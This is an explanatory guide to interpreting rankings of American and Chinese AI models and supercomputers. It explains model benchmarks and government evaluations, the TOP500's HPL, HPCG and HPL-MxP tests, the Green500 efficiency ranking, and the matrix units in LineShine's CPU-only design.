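# How to read rankings of American and Chinese AI models and supercomputers

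## What is being ranked, and why the answers conflict

Rankings of AI models and supercomputers order machines, software or whole countries by a measured score. Journalists and officials often read them as the standings in a contest between the United States and China, and in 2026 the standings contradicted each other. In April the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute HAI, said the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In May CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. In June a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, in first place (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). In July Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3,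 a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had ended America's commanding lead.

LineShine is a single machine, while the other three headlines are about models, which are software. Readers tend to treat all four as claims about countries, and the press helps them do so. The Associated Press, for example, said in *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) that people sometimes view the TOP500 as a measure of a nation's technological prowess. Machines, models and countries have to be considered separately before anyone can say what a result for one means for another.

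### Models

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given date, so a model can lose the label without changing. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind newer American models, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

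Developers need computing power both to train a model and to run it. In *training*, they feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust its weights to improve its output. For a frontier model, this occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Running* the model means computing answers for users with the weights fixed. One answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but a popular model produces an enormous number of answers. A country short of chips might therefore train an excellent model and still struggle to serve it to many people, and a ranking of models by quality would not show this.

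Companies also differ in what they release. Most of the leading American models are *closed*, which means they stay on servers the developer controls and outsiders can use them only through an app or a paid connection. Many of the leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on rented cloud servers, but it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through those companies' cloud services. Whoever runs an open-weight model has to choose the chips and settings, and a bad choice can lower the score. CAISI guarded against this by first reproducing some of the developer's published results.

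A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the choice of tasks can make the same two models look level or far apart. CAISI gave problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament for high-school students to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model in its May evaluation, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek solved 96 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 99 percent. On an unpublished CAISI test that involves rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Both results can be accurate, because the mathematics problems have become too easy to separate strong models. An evaluator who relied on those problems would report a near tie.

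Estimates of the gap in months differ for similar reasons, and because they date from different weeks and cover different sets of models. In July, Guancha quoted Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the rating site Arena, as putting open models, and Chinese ones in particular, perhaps two or three months behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in September, reported an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published on the same site in November, described a possible lag of up to nine months.

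### Machines

A supercomputer is a large number of processors that work together on one problem over a fast network. The processors come in two broad kinds. A *CPU* is the general-purpose chip found in every laptop, good at following long and varied sequences of instructions. A *GPU*, first designed for video game graphics, has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits AI well, because training and running a model is mostly multiplying huge tables of numbers. GPUs and other chips built for massively parallel arithmetic, such as Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend, are called *accelerators*. LineShine is unusual among the fastest supercomputers because it uses only CPUs.

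Engineers rate supercomputers by how many arithmetic operations they complete each second on numbers with a fractional part. One *exaflop/s* is a billion billion (10^18) operations per second. LineShine scored a little under 2.2 exaflop/s.

The unit means little without the *precision*, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. With 64 bits (FP64), a number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits. Scientific simulations often need that many because small rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. With 16 bits (FP16), a number carries about three digits, and four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. AI models work rather well at these lower precisions. The chip maker NVIDIA lists Kimi K3 as a model with 4-bit weights, so its 2.8 trillion weights fit into roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory. At 64 bits each, they would need more than 22 terabytes.

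Chips can also usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so an exaflop/s in an advertisement for an AI data center is a different quantity from an exaflop/s on the TOP500. LineShine's score is for 64-bit arithmetic, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). A professor at the university led the machine's design.

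### Countries

Nobody can sit a country down to take a benchmark. A ranker has to pick something that stands for it, and there are many candidates. One is the country's best model. Another is the number of companies that can build a good one, on which China looks stronger: Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, set three American champions against a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese developers. Physical plant and money favor the United States. In a summary of the AI Index, MeriTalk (2026) reported that the country hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other, and that private AI investment there reached $285.9 billion in 2025. These figures come from the same publication as the "effectively closed" gap between models. (A count of buildings is also a crude measure, since one data center may hold a few hundred chips and another a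 few hundred thousand.)

Even a count of chips requires deciding which country to count them under. Suppose a Chinese company rents American-designed chips in a Malaysian data center owned by a Singaporean firm. The chips count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by owner, Chinese by user, and American by designer. The TOP500 assigns countries by location, so JUPITER Booster, the fifth-fastest machine, is a German entry although its chips are Nvidia's.

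### Why first place does not carry over

Chips train and run models, and countries host, own or rent chips, so the three kinds of ranking are related, but only loosely.

LineShine's first place shows that Chinese engineers can design processors and a network for a very fast scientific computer, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. The ranking is based on a test of solving equations at high precision. On a companion test that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth, behind three American machines. The experts Reuters interviewed for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in the AI race.

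Self-sufficiency matters to Beijing because of American export controls. The US government first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*), and US-led restrictions also cover the machines that make such chips. Axios reported that Chinese companies have still obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks.

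A good Chinese model is therefore poor evidence about Chinese chips. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation* (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling its models on an industrial scale. The size of each part is disputed and cannot be determined from a model's score. The model need not even run on Chinese hardware during testing, since CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia GPUs.

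Owning many chips does not guarantee a leading model right away either. Meta is among the world's largest buyers of AI chips, yet in March 2026 its best model scored 1,335 on Arena, well below the 1,424 scored by DeepSeek, a much smaller company. By September, a new Meta model had passed Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's list. Computing power seems to be more an advantage that a company can use well or badly than a measure of its success.

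### Who does the ranking

The TOP500 is a ranking of supercomputers that specialists first compiled in 1993 and now update every June and November. American machines have mostly dominated it, as Scientific American notes in *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. The top ten did not change in the November 2026 edition, and China's LineShine remained first (TOP500, 2026).

Stanford's AI Index is an academic yearbook that mostly compiles other people's measurements. It takes its figure for the gap between American and Chinese models from Arena, a company that grew out of research at Berkeley. Arena's website shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better, and the company turns the votes into ratings. The Axios story also relied on Arena's results, so two of the year's four conflicting headlines are based on one voting site, while CAISI's figure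 of eight months comes from counting solved tasks. People may well like two models' answers about equally even when one model can finish much harder work, so this difference in method probably explains much of the contradiction.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs benchmarks, combines results from many benchmarks into a single ability score, and estimates the world's stock of AI chips.

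CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the one in the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The evaluations that the center published through the summer of 2026 use the name CAISI.

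CAISI evaluates AI models for the US government, which has a stake in how American models rank against Chinese ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST has described it as a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. It is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to another Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, but this seems overstated, since NIST lists an item on a Chinese model released in mid-August, as well as new draft guidelines.

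CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is also a government body and focuses on dangerous capabilities. A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed the model well below the newest American models at hacking tasks.

Finally, developers rank their own models, releasing nearly every new one with a table of scores they chose and measured themselves. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, placed its model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI used its own unpublished programming test and measured GLM-5.2 significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

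### Questions to put to a ranking

1. What task did the test set, and what does a high score on it require?
2. What kind of chips did the work, and at what precision?
3. Which machines or models are missing from the list?
4. If the gap is a percentage, what is it a percentage of?
5. If the gap is in months, which models and which trend line produced it?
6. Who ran the test, with what tools, settings and budget?
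7. If the score belongs to a country, which indicators went into it, and with what weights?
8. Does the policy that someone draws from the ranking depend on the thing it measured?

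## What a supercomputer benchmark measures

LineShine ranks first in the TOP500 because of its result on one test, High Performance Linpack (HPL). TOP500 also publishes results for two other tests, HPCG and HPL-MxP, and for energy efficiency, in a ranking called the Green500. LineShine beats El Capitan, the American machine that previously led the list, on HPL and HPCG, but loses to it on HPL-MxP and efficiency. Neither machine's hardware changes between tests, so the difference comes from the task.

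### HPL

HPL is a program that solves linear equations. A school exercise might give two of them, 2x + y = 5 and 4x + 5y = 13, and ask for x and y. HPL solves tens of millions of equations with as many unknowns. Mathematicians write the problem as Ax = b, where A is a matrix (a table) of coefficients with n rows and n columns, x is now the list of all the unknowns, and b is the list of numbers on the right-hand side. The matrix is *dense*, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation.

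A run goes like this:

1. The program fills A and b with random numbers and spreads them over the memory of all the processors.
2. It eliminates the unknowns one at a time. In the school example it would first move 4x + 5y = 13 to the top, because 4 is the largest coefficient of x, and then subtract half of that equation from the other one. This leaves −1.5y = −1.5. Choosing the largest coefficient is called *pivoting*, and it keeps the program from dividing by tiny numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. At the end, the program has rewritten A (with its rows reordered) as the product of two triangular matrices. L holds the multipliers, such as the half above, and U holds the coefficients that remain. This step is the *LU factorization*.
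3. It works backwards to the answer: y is 1, so x is 2.
4. It puts the answer back into the original equations. The leftover error must be small enough for 64-bit rounding to explain it, or the run does not count.
5. It divides the number of arithmetic operations by the time in seconds.

The operation count comes from a formula. After k unknowns have been eliminated, a block of n − k rows and n − k columns remains, and the next elimination takes one multiplication and one subtraction for nearly every entry in the block, or about 2(n − k)² operations. Adding this up over all n unknowns gives about (2/3)n³. Step 3 adds about 2n², which is negligible when n is in the millions.

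If n is 25 million, the factorization needs about 1.04 × 10^22 operations. The matrix has 6.25 × 10^14 entries of eight bytes each, so it fills 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) of memory. At LineShine's speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, the factorization takes about 79 minutes.

Owners choose n, and usually take about the largest matrix that fits in memory. The full June list, by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), gives the sizes they used. El Capitan's n was 24.8 million, close to the example, and its run works out to about 93 minutes. LineShine's n was 37.6 million. Its matrix filled 11.3 petabytes, and its run took 3.56 × 10^22 operations and about four and a half hours. The score is a rate, so a long run does not raise it by itself, but a larger matrix generally helps a little. The arithmetic grows with n³ and the amount of data only with n², so the processors spend less of their time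 waiting for data.

The same relation determines which machines do well. With n at 25 million, there are about 17 million operations for every number in the matrix. A processor can fetch a small block of numbers and do a lot of arithmetic on it before fetching the next, so slow memory hardly matters. A high HPL score requires a very large number of 64-bit arithmetic units, a network good enough to keep them busy, and hardware that can run for hours without a fault.

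TOP500 bars methods of multiplying matrices that use fewer operations than the standard method, because an owner who used them would get credit for arithmetic the machine never did. It also bars doing the work at lower precision and correcting the answer afterwards, a technique useful enough to have its own benchmark, HPL-MxP.

### Measured and theoretical speed

TOP500 lists two speeds for each machine. *Rmax* is the speed measured on HPL, and it determines the machine's rank. *Rpeak* is a theoretical ceiling, calculated by multiplying the number of processor cores by their clock rate and by the number of operations each core can complete per cycle. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, so its listed Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s corresponds to 128 operations per core per cycle.

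El Capitan's Rpeak is 2.821 exaflop/s, so a ranking by theoretical speed would put the American machine first by about 3 percent. LineShine has the higher Rmax because it reached 80 percent of its Rpeak on HPL, while El Capitan reached 64 percent. Among the top machines, this share ranges from 51 percent for Aurora, an American machine in fourth place, to 82 percent for Fugaku, a Japanese machine in ninth. These percentages are rough because, as TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) explains, Rpeak is based on the advertised clock rate, and some processors can run faster.

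The distinction between peak speed and Rmax also matters outside the TOP500. A speed announced for a machine that hasn't been built must be a peak figure, because nobody can have run HPL on it. Comparing this figure with another machine's Rmax would overstate the new machine's speed by a quarter if its ratio of Rmax to peak matched LineShine's, and would nearly double it if the ratio matched Aurora's.

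### HPCG

Most large simulations produce *sparse* matrices, in which nearly all the entries are zero. To simulate how heat spreads through a block of metal, for example, an engineer divides the block into a grid of points, and the temperature at each point depends directly only on its neighbors. With a billion grid points, the matrix has 10^18 entries, but if each point interacts only with itself and the 26 points around it, only about 27 billion entries are not zero.

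High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) sets a problem of this kind. Eliminating unknowns would be wasteful here, because it fills in many of the zeros, so the program starts from a guess and improves it. In each round, it

- multiplies the sparse matrix by a list of numbers that gives the current direction of search;
- adds up products across the whole machine to decide how far to move in that direction;
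- updates the guess and computes how far it still is from solving the equations;
- solves a rough, cheap version of the problem on coarser grids to pick the next direction.

The HPCG score is also operations divided by time, but the benchmark mostly tests memory and communication rather than arithmetic. In the multiplication, the processor uses each coefficient for one multiplication and one addition, then needs the next. A coefficient and its position take up about 12 bytes, so each operation requires roughly 6 bytes from memory. To run HPCG at its HPL speed, LineShine would have to read about 13 exabytes per second, over a thousand times the size of its entire HPL matrix. The sums across the machine cause further delay because every processor has to wait until all the others have contributed.

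HPCG scores are far lower than HPL scores. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists 22.00 petaflop/s for LineShine and 17.41 for El Capitan. A petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s. The table compares these scores with those of four other machines, using the June figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| Machine (country) | HPL rank | HPL, petaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
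| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2,198.4 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2 | 1,809.0 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 3 | 1,353.0 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (US) | 4 | 1,012.0 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 9 | 442.0 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 21 | 135.4 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

On HPCG, LineShine and El Capitan both reach only about 1 percent of their HPL speed. Fugaku, which dates from 2020, reaches 3.6 percent because its processors have fast memory relative to the amount of arithmetic they can do. It has a fifth of LineShine's HPL speed but almost three-quarters of its HPCG speed.

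LineShine's lead over El Capitan is slightly larger on HPCG (26 percent) than on HPL (22 percent). This is good evidence against the suspicion that its designers built it to top a list and sacrificed everything HPL does not test. Such a machine would have plenty of arithmetic units but poor memory, and would do badly on HPCG.

The HPCG ranking is incomplete. Germany's JUPITER Booster is missing because its operators have not submitted a result, so readers can't infer its speed from its absence.

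### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP (MxP stands for "mixed precision") uses the shortcut that HPL forbids. It does the factorization, which is nearly all of the work, with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. This quickly gives an inaccurate answer, which the program then corrects by *iterative refinement*.

For example, suppose a calculator can divide only roughly and uses 0.14 for 1/7. To solve 7x = 10, it multiplies 10 by 0.14 and gets 1.4. An exact check shows that 7 × 1.4 is 9.8, which is 0.2 too little. Multiplying this shortfall by 0.14 gives a correction of 0.028, so the second answer is 1.428. The next check finds a shortfall of 0.004, and the third answer is 1.42856. The true value is 1.428571…, and each correction has cut the error by a factor of fifty, even though the calculator used 0.14 for 1/7 throughout.

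In HPL-MxP, the low-precision L and U play the part of the 0.14. The program checks its answer against the original equations in 64-bit arithmetic, uses L and U to turn the error into a correction, and repeats. Each round costs on the order of n² operations, against n³ for the factorization, so the repair is cheap. The final answer is as accurate as HPL's. (The program does get an easier matrix, one chosen so that it can skip the pivoting.)

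The organizers compute the HPL-MxP score by dividing HPL's operation count by the total time, including the time spent correcting the low-precision result. The ratio of a machine's HPL-MxP score to its HPL score is therefore how many times faster the machine solves a problem of the same size by using lower precision.

El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaflop/s, followed by Aurora with 11.6 and Frontier with 11.4. LineShine is fourth with 7.9227, narrowly ahead of JUPITER Booster, which scored 7.9221 with less than half of LineShine's HPL speed. LineShine's speedup is only 3.6, which TOP500 attributes to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

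TOP500 gives El Capitan's speedup on HPL-MxP over HPL as 9.6 in one place and 9.2 in another. The first figure is the HPL-MxP score divided by an older HPL result of 1.742 exaflop/s, which insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported in June. The second is the same score divided by the current HPL result of 1.809 exaflop/s. The HPL-MxP run used about 97 percent of the cores in the current HPL entry, so El Capitan might score slightly higher on HPL-MxP if its operators repeated the test.

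HPL-MxP is the closest of the three speed tests to AI work, because both consist mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication. Two machines can compare very differently on HPL and HPL-MxP. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from recent Nvidia chips, has 6 percent of LineShine's HPL speed but 42 percent of its HPL-MxP speed. Tom's Hardware concluded from LineShine's fourth place on HPL-MxP that it is a champion at 64-bit arithmetic but not a world-leading machine for training AI. That seems right, although HPL-MxP solves equations rather than training a model, so its score does not measure how well a machine's network or software would handle a real training run.

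### The Green500

The Green500 ranks the machines on the TOP500 by HPL speed per watt. LineShine ran at 2.198 exaflop/s on 42.2 megawatts, which is 52.07 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt. El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts and reached 60.94 gigaflops per watt. LineShine ran 22 percent faster than El Capitan but used 42 percent more power. It is still about twice as efficient as Aurora.

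Neither machine comes near the top of the Green500. The leader is KAIROS, a small French machine that reached 73.28 gigaflops per watt and ranked 446th in the TOP500 in June. It would take more than 700 machines of its size to match LineShine's speed. According to TOP500, efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows. The top three machines in the Green500 illustrate this, since they share one design and the smallest ranks first. LineShine and El Capitan are both very large, so it is fairer to compare them with each other than with KAIROS.

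Some Green500 figures are also higher than the machine's listed speed divided by its listed power, probably because owners may submit a separate run tuned for efficiency. KAIROS has a published figure of 73, but the division gives about 66. For LineShine and El Capitan, the division gives exactly the published values.

The Green500 uses HPL, so it measures efficiency only at 64-bit arithmetic. The HPL-MxP scores don't include power readings. If each machine drew as much power on HPL-MxP as it does on HPL, El Capitan would be about three times as efficient as LineShine at low precision, compared with its 17 percent lead on the Green500.

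### LineShine against El Capitan

| Measure | LineShine | El Capitan | LineShine divided by El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL, exaflop/s | 2.198 | 1.809 | 1.22 |
| HPCG, petaflop/s | 22.00 | 17.41 | 1.26 |
| HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | 7.92 | 16.7 | 0.47 |
| Efficiency, gigaflops per watt | 52.07 | 60.94 | 0.85 |

El Capitan, the second-place machine, leads on two of the four rows and has the widest margin in the table. In the earlier example with 25 million equations, LineShine would finish in 79 minutes at full 64-bit precision and El Capitan in 96. With the low-precision shortcut, El Capitan would need about 10 minutes and LineShine about 22.

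Averaging the rows would not settle which machine is better, because the result depends on which rows are included. El Capitan comes out ahead on the geometric mean of all four ratios, but LineShine does if HPL-MxP is left out. It makes more sense to use the row that most resembles the intended work. A climate scientist would probably care most about HPCG, and someone with a fixed electricity budget about the last row. For anyone using the TOP500 as evidence about AI, the sensible place to start is HPL-MxP, where the American machine is more than twice as fast.

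Readers also need to check the units, since news reports sometimes confuse petaflop/s with exaflop/s. For example, *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Открытые системы, gave LineShine's HPL score as 2198 exaflop/s but put the combined speed of all 500 machines at 19.57 exaflop/s.

### Counting by country

The scores of both machines carried over unchanged to the November 2026 list. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the United States has 163 of the 500 systems on that list and China has 18, which puts China seventh. In June, the United States had 162, Japan 44, Germany 41 and China 30, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). The institute also counted about 154 systems for Europe as a whole, only about eight fewer than the United States.

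Counting each country's systems gives LineShine the same weight as the 500th-place machine, which is about 770 times slower. Measuring each country's share of total performance corrects for this. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports a total of 19.57 exaflop/s for the November list and an entry level of 2.857 petaflop/s. These figures and the top ten scores are enough to calculate a minimum share for each country.

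The four American machines in the top ten add up to 4.74 exaflop/s. The other 159 American machines must each have at least the entry-level score, which adds at least 0.45 exaflop/s. The American share of the list's total is therefore at least 26 percent. The true figure is higher, because many of those 159 machines are far above the entry level. China's LineShine accounts for 11.2 percent of the total, and counting the other 17 Chinese systems at the entry level brings China to at least 11.5 percent. China's true share is probably not much larger, since TOP500 noted in November that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

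| November 2026 list | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rank | 2 | 1 |
| Number of systems | 163 | 18 |
| Share of systems | 32.6% | 3.6% |
| Share of performance | at least 26% | at least 11.5% |

China has the fastest machine, but the United States has nine times as many machines and a large lead in total performance, though well short of nine to one. In November 2019, by contrast, China had more systems, 227 to America's 118, but the United States had a larger share of total performance, 37.8 percent to China's 31.9 percent, according to CDRInfo.

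China's count has fallen sharply since then because old entries expired and Chinese owners had largely stopped submitting new ones, so the fall does not show that Chinese computing has collapsed. The Chinese trade outlet 半导体产业纵横 (2026), in *TOP500新增28套超算*, reports that China had 173 systems on the list in November 2021 and has 18 now. It found that 28 systems dropped off the list in November 2026, 14 of them in China. Most of the 28 were clusters with Intel processors from 2017 to 2019 that had become too slow for the list. China added just one system to that list, a cloud platform of the state-owned company China Telecom.

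A single submission can also change the list's total substantially. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the list's combined performance grew from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, and LineShine accounted for nearly three-fifths of the increase. If its developers had built the machine but not submitted it, the total would have grown much less, even though the world's computing power would have been the same.

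### Objections to HPL, and the case for keeping it

Specialists have complained for decades that HPL does not represent what people use supercomputers for. Few simulations involve huge dense matrices, and an operator who buys a machine with HPL in mind may spend money on arithmetic units that sit idle waiting for data. Aurora, for example, is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on HPL but about a third as fast on HPCG. A laboratory whose programs resemble HPCG would be much better off with Fugaku, even though it ranks five places lower on the list.

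TOP500's own organizers accept much of this. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's compilers, helped write the original Linpack software in the 1970s and later helped design HPCG as a corrective. In its June announcement, TOP500 described HPCG as a test of "real-world application patterns" and contrasted it with raw arithmetic speed. But HPCG is also an extreme case. Many real programs reuse their data more than HPCG does and less than HPL does, so a machine's useful speed will probably fall between its two scores.

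The main argument for HPL is continuity. The first list, in 1993, was a one-time exercise for a small conference in Germany, but its founders compiled a second later that year and found the comparison valuable enough to continue. The test has stayed essentially the same, so LineShine's score can be compared with that of the first machine to lead the list, which ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s. LineShine is about 37 million times faster. A new test, however realistic, would need decades to build up a comparable record. HPL also works on machines of any size and includes a check of the answer that makes wrong results easy to catch.

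This is a good reason to use HPL to track the progress of supercomputers over time, but a weaker reason to use it to choose between two machines in the same year, when continuity doesn't help and HPCG and HPL-MxP results are often available.

Continuity also requires roughly the same kinds of owners to keep taking part, but the mix has changed. 半导体产业纵横 counted 258 industrial systems in November 2021 and 146 five years later. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) looks only at the machines new to each edition, because the full list includes only machines whose owners happened to submit results. Individual machines' HPL scores can still be compared across years, but national totals are much harder to compare because a change in them may reflect new machines or only a change in who runs the test.

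## Comparing machines with and without GPUs

LineShine tops the TOP500 without GPUs, while the next four machines get most of their speed from them. *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* (Harold, 2026) attributes its win to "enormous numbers of ordinary processors" and a lot of electricity. LineShine does use a lot of electricity, but it has only about as many processors as El Capitan, and each of LineShine's processors contains a type of arithmetic hardware usually associated with GPUs.

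### How a chip divides its area

A chip has room for a limited number of transistors, which its designers divide among control, memory and arithmetic. Control circuits read the program's instructions and determine which operation runs next. On-chip memory keeps data near the arithmetic circuits, because fetching a number from outside the chip takes far longer than multiplying it.

A conventional CPU uses most of its area for control and memory. Everyday programs are full of decisions, so each core has elaborate circuits that predict which instructions will come next and start running them early. These circuits make the core fast but leave little room for arithmetic.

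In a GPU, one control circuit directs a group of arithmetic units, typically 32 or 64, that work in step. Sharing the control circuit leaves more room on the chip for arithmetic units. The GPU also needs less on-chip memory for each unit, because it switches to another group of tasks when one has to wait for data.

AI accelerators are even more specialized. In Google's first TPU, which entered service in 2015, control circuits took up about 2 percent of the chip, arithmetic circuits about 30 percent and data memory about 37 percent. Huawei builds the cores of its Ascend chips around a unit that multiplies two 16-by-16 tables of numbers in one step, and adds smaller units for other work.

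A unit of this kind is called a *matrix unit*. It helps because modern chips can usually do arithmetic faster than their memory can supply data. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has thousands of multipliers, but its memory can transfer only about 384 32-bit numbers per clock cycle. Multiplying two long lists entry by entry requires reading two numbers and writing one for every multiplication, so the memory can support only about 128 multiplications per cycle, and most of the multipliers sit idle. Matrix multiplication avoids this problem because it uses every number many times.

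A matrix unit might take eight numbers from one matrix and eight from another, and multiply each of the first eight by each of the second eight. This gives 64 products from 16 inputs, and the unit adds the products to an 8-by-8 table stored inside it. It repeats this with the next 16 numbers until the table holds a finished block of the answer. A *vector unit*, the older design, would multiply the same 16 numbers in pairs and get only eight products.

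A machine without GPUs can still have much of what makes GPUs fast. Nvidia has included matrix units in its data center GPUs since 2017, and CPU designers have since added them too. Arm, the British company behind the processor designs in most phones, calls its version the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). According to *SMEPilot* (2026), Apple's M4 was the first publicly available chip reported to support it. Sanca and Ailamaki studied an architecture that combines matrix units in CPU cores with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that GPUs use.

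### What each design asks of programmers

On a CPU machine, a programmer can usually compile an existing program, run it, find the slow parts and rewrite only those. On a GPU machine, the programmer first has to choose which parts to run on the GPU and split them into thousands of similar small tasks. On many machines, the program must also copy data between the CPU's memory and the GPU's. El Capitan avoids this because its chips combine CPU and GPU cores that share memory. But suitable programs run much faster on GPUs, and Nvidia's customers can use a large collection of mature software.

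Programmers of TPUs and Ascend chips mostly write in an AI framework such as PyTorch and rely on the manufacturer's compiler to translate their code for the chip. This is convenient for standard models, but an unusual operation may run slowly or require hand-written code.

In May, Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* listed the benefits of using one kind of processor with one memory space, including simpler programming and no transfers between CPU and GPU. Early users found LineShine harder to program than this suggests. In *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured 450 gigabytes per second when cores read from the nearest high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only 45 when they read from the other processor's HBM in the same node (a unit of two processors). Programmers still have to plan carefully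 where to put their data, much as they do on a GPU.

The software also needed changes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that PyTorch could compute and communicate simultaneously on GPUs but had no ready way to do so on CPUs, so they wrote their own. They reserved five of every 38 cores for communication and one for the operating system, leaving 32 for computing. Their improvements made their largest model train five times faster on LineShine, compared with 2.9 times faster on a Chinese machine with GPU-like accelerators, so the original software was probably less suited to LineShine.

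LineShine's matrix units have one advantage for programmers. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, notes that each thread (a single stream of instructions) fills its own small table, whereas a GPU needs many threads to cooperate on one multiplication. This makes small or oddly shaped matrices easier to handle, though he expects this design to use more energy per operation.

### Inside LineShine's processor

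LineShine's LX2 processor has 304 cores, which means the machine has 45,360 processors, each with a theoretical peak of 60.3 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second). This peak corresponds to 128 operations per core per cycle, or 64 multiply-adds, since a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. That is exactly enough to update each entry in an 8-by-8 table once per cycle. A fast conventional server core manages only about 32 operations per cycle at 64-bit precision, so the LX2 very probably contains matrix units.

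Technical papers confirm this. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on LineShine, reports 22,680 nodes with two processors each, again 45,360 in total. It describes the LX2 as an Arm processor with vector and matrix units in every core. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) identifies the 60.3 teraflop/s as the peak of the matrix units.

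Programs that cannot use the matrix units have a much lower peak speed. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) puts the matrix units' peak at about four times that of the vector units, so without matrix multiplication the whole machine's peak would be about 0.7 exaflop/s.

Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of HBM, which can deliver about 4 terabytes per second, and 256 gigabytes of ordinary server memory (DDR), which is roughly sixteen times slower. The matrix in LineShine's HPL run was nearly eight times as large as the machine's total HBM, so most of it must have been in the slower memory. HPL tolerates this because it reuses data heavily. Each of El Capitan's chips has 128 gigabytes of HBM, four times as much as an LX2.

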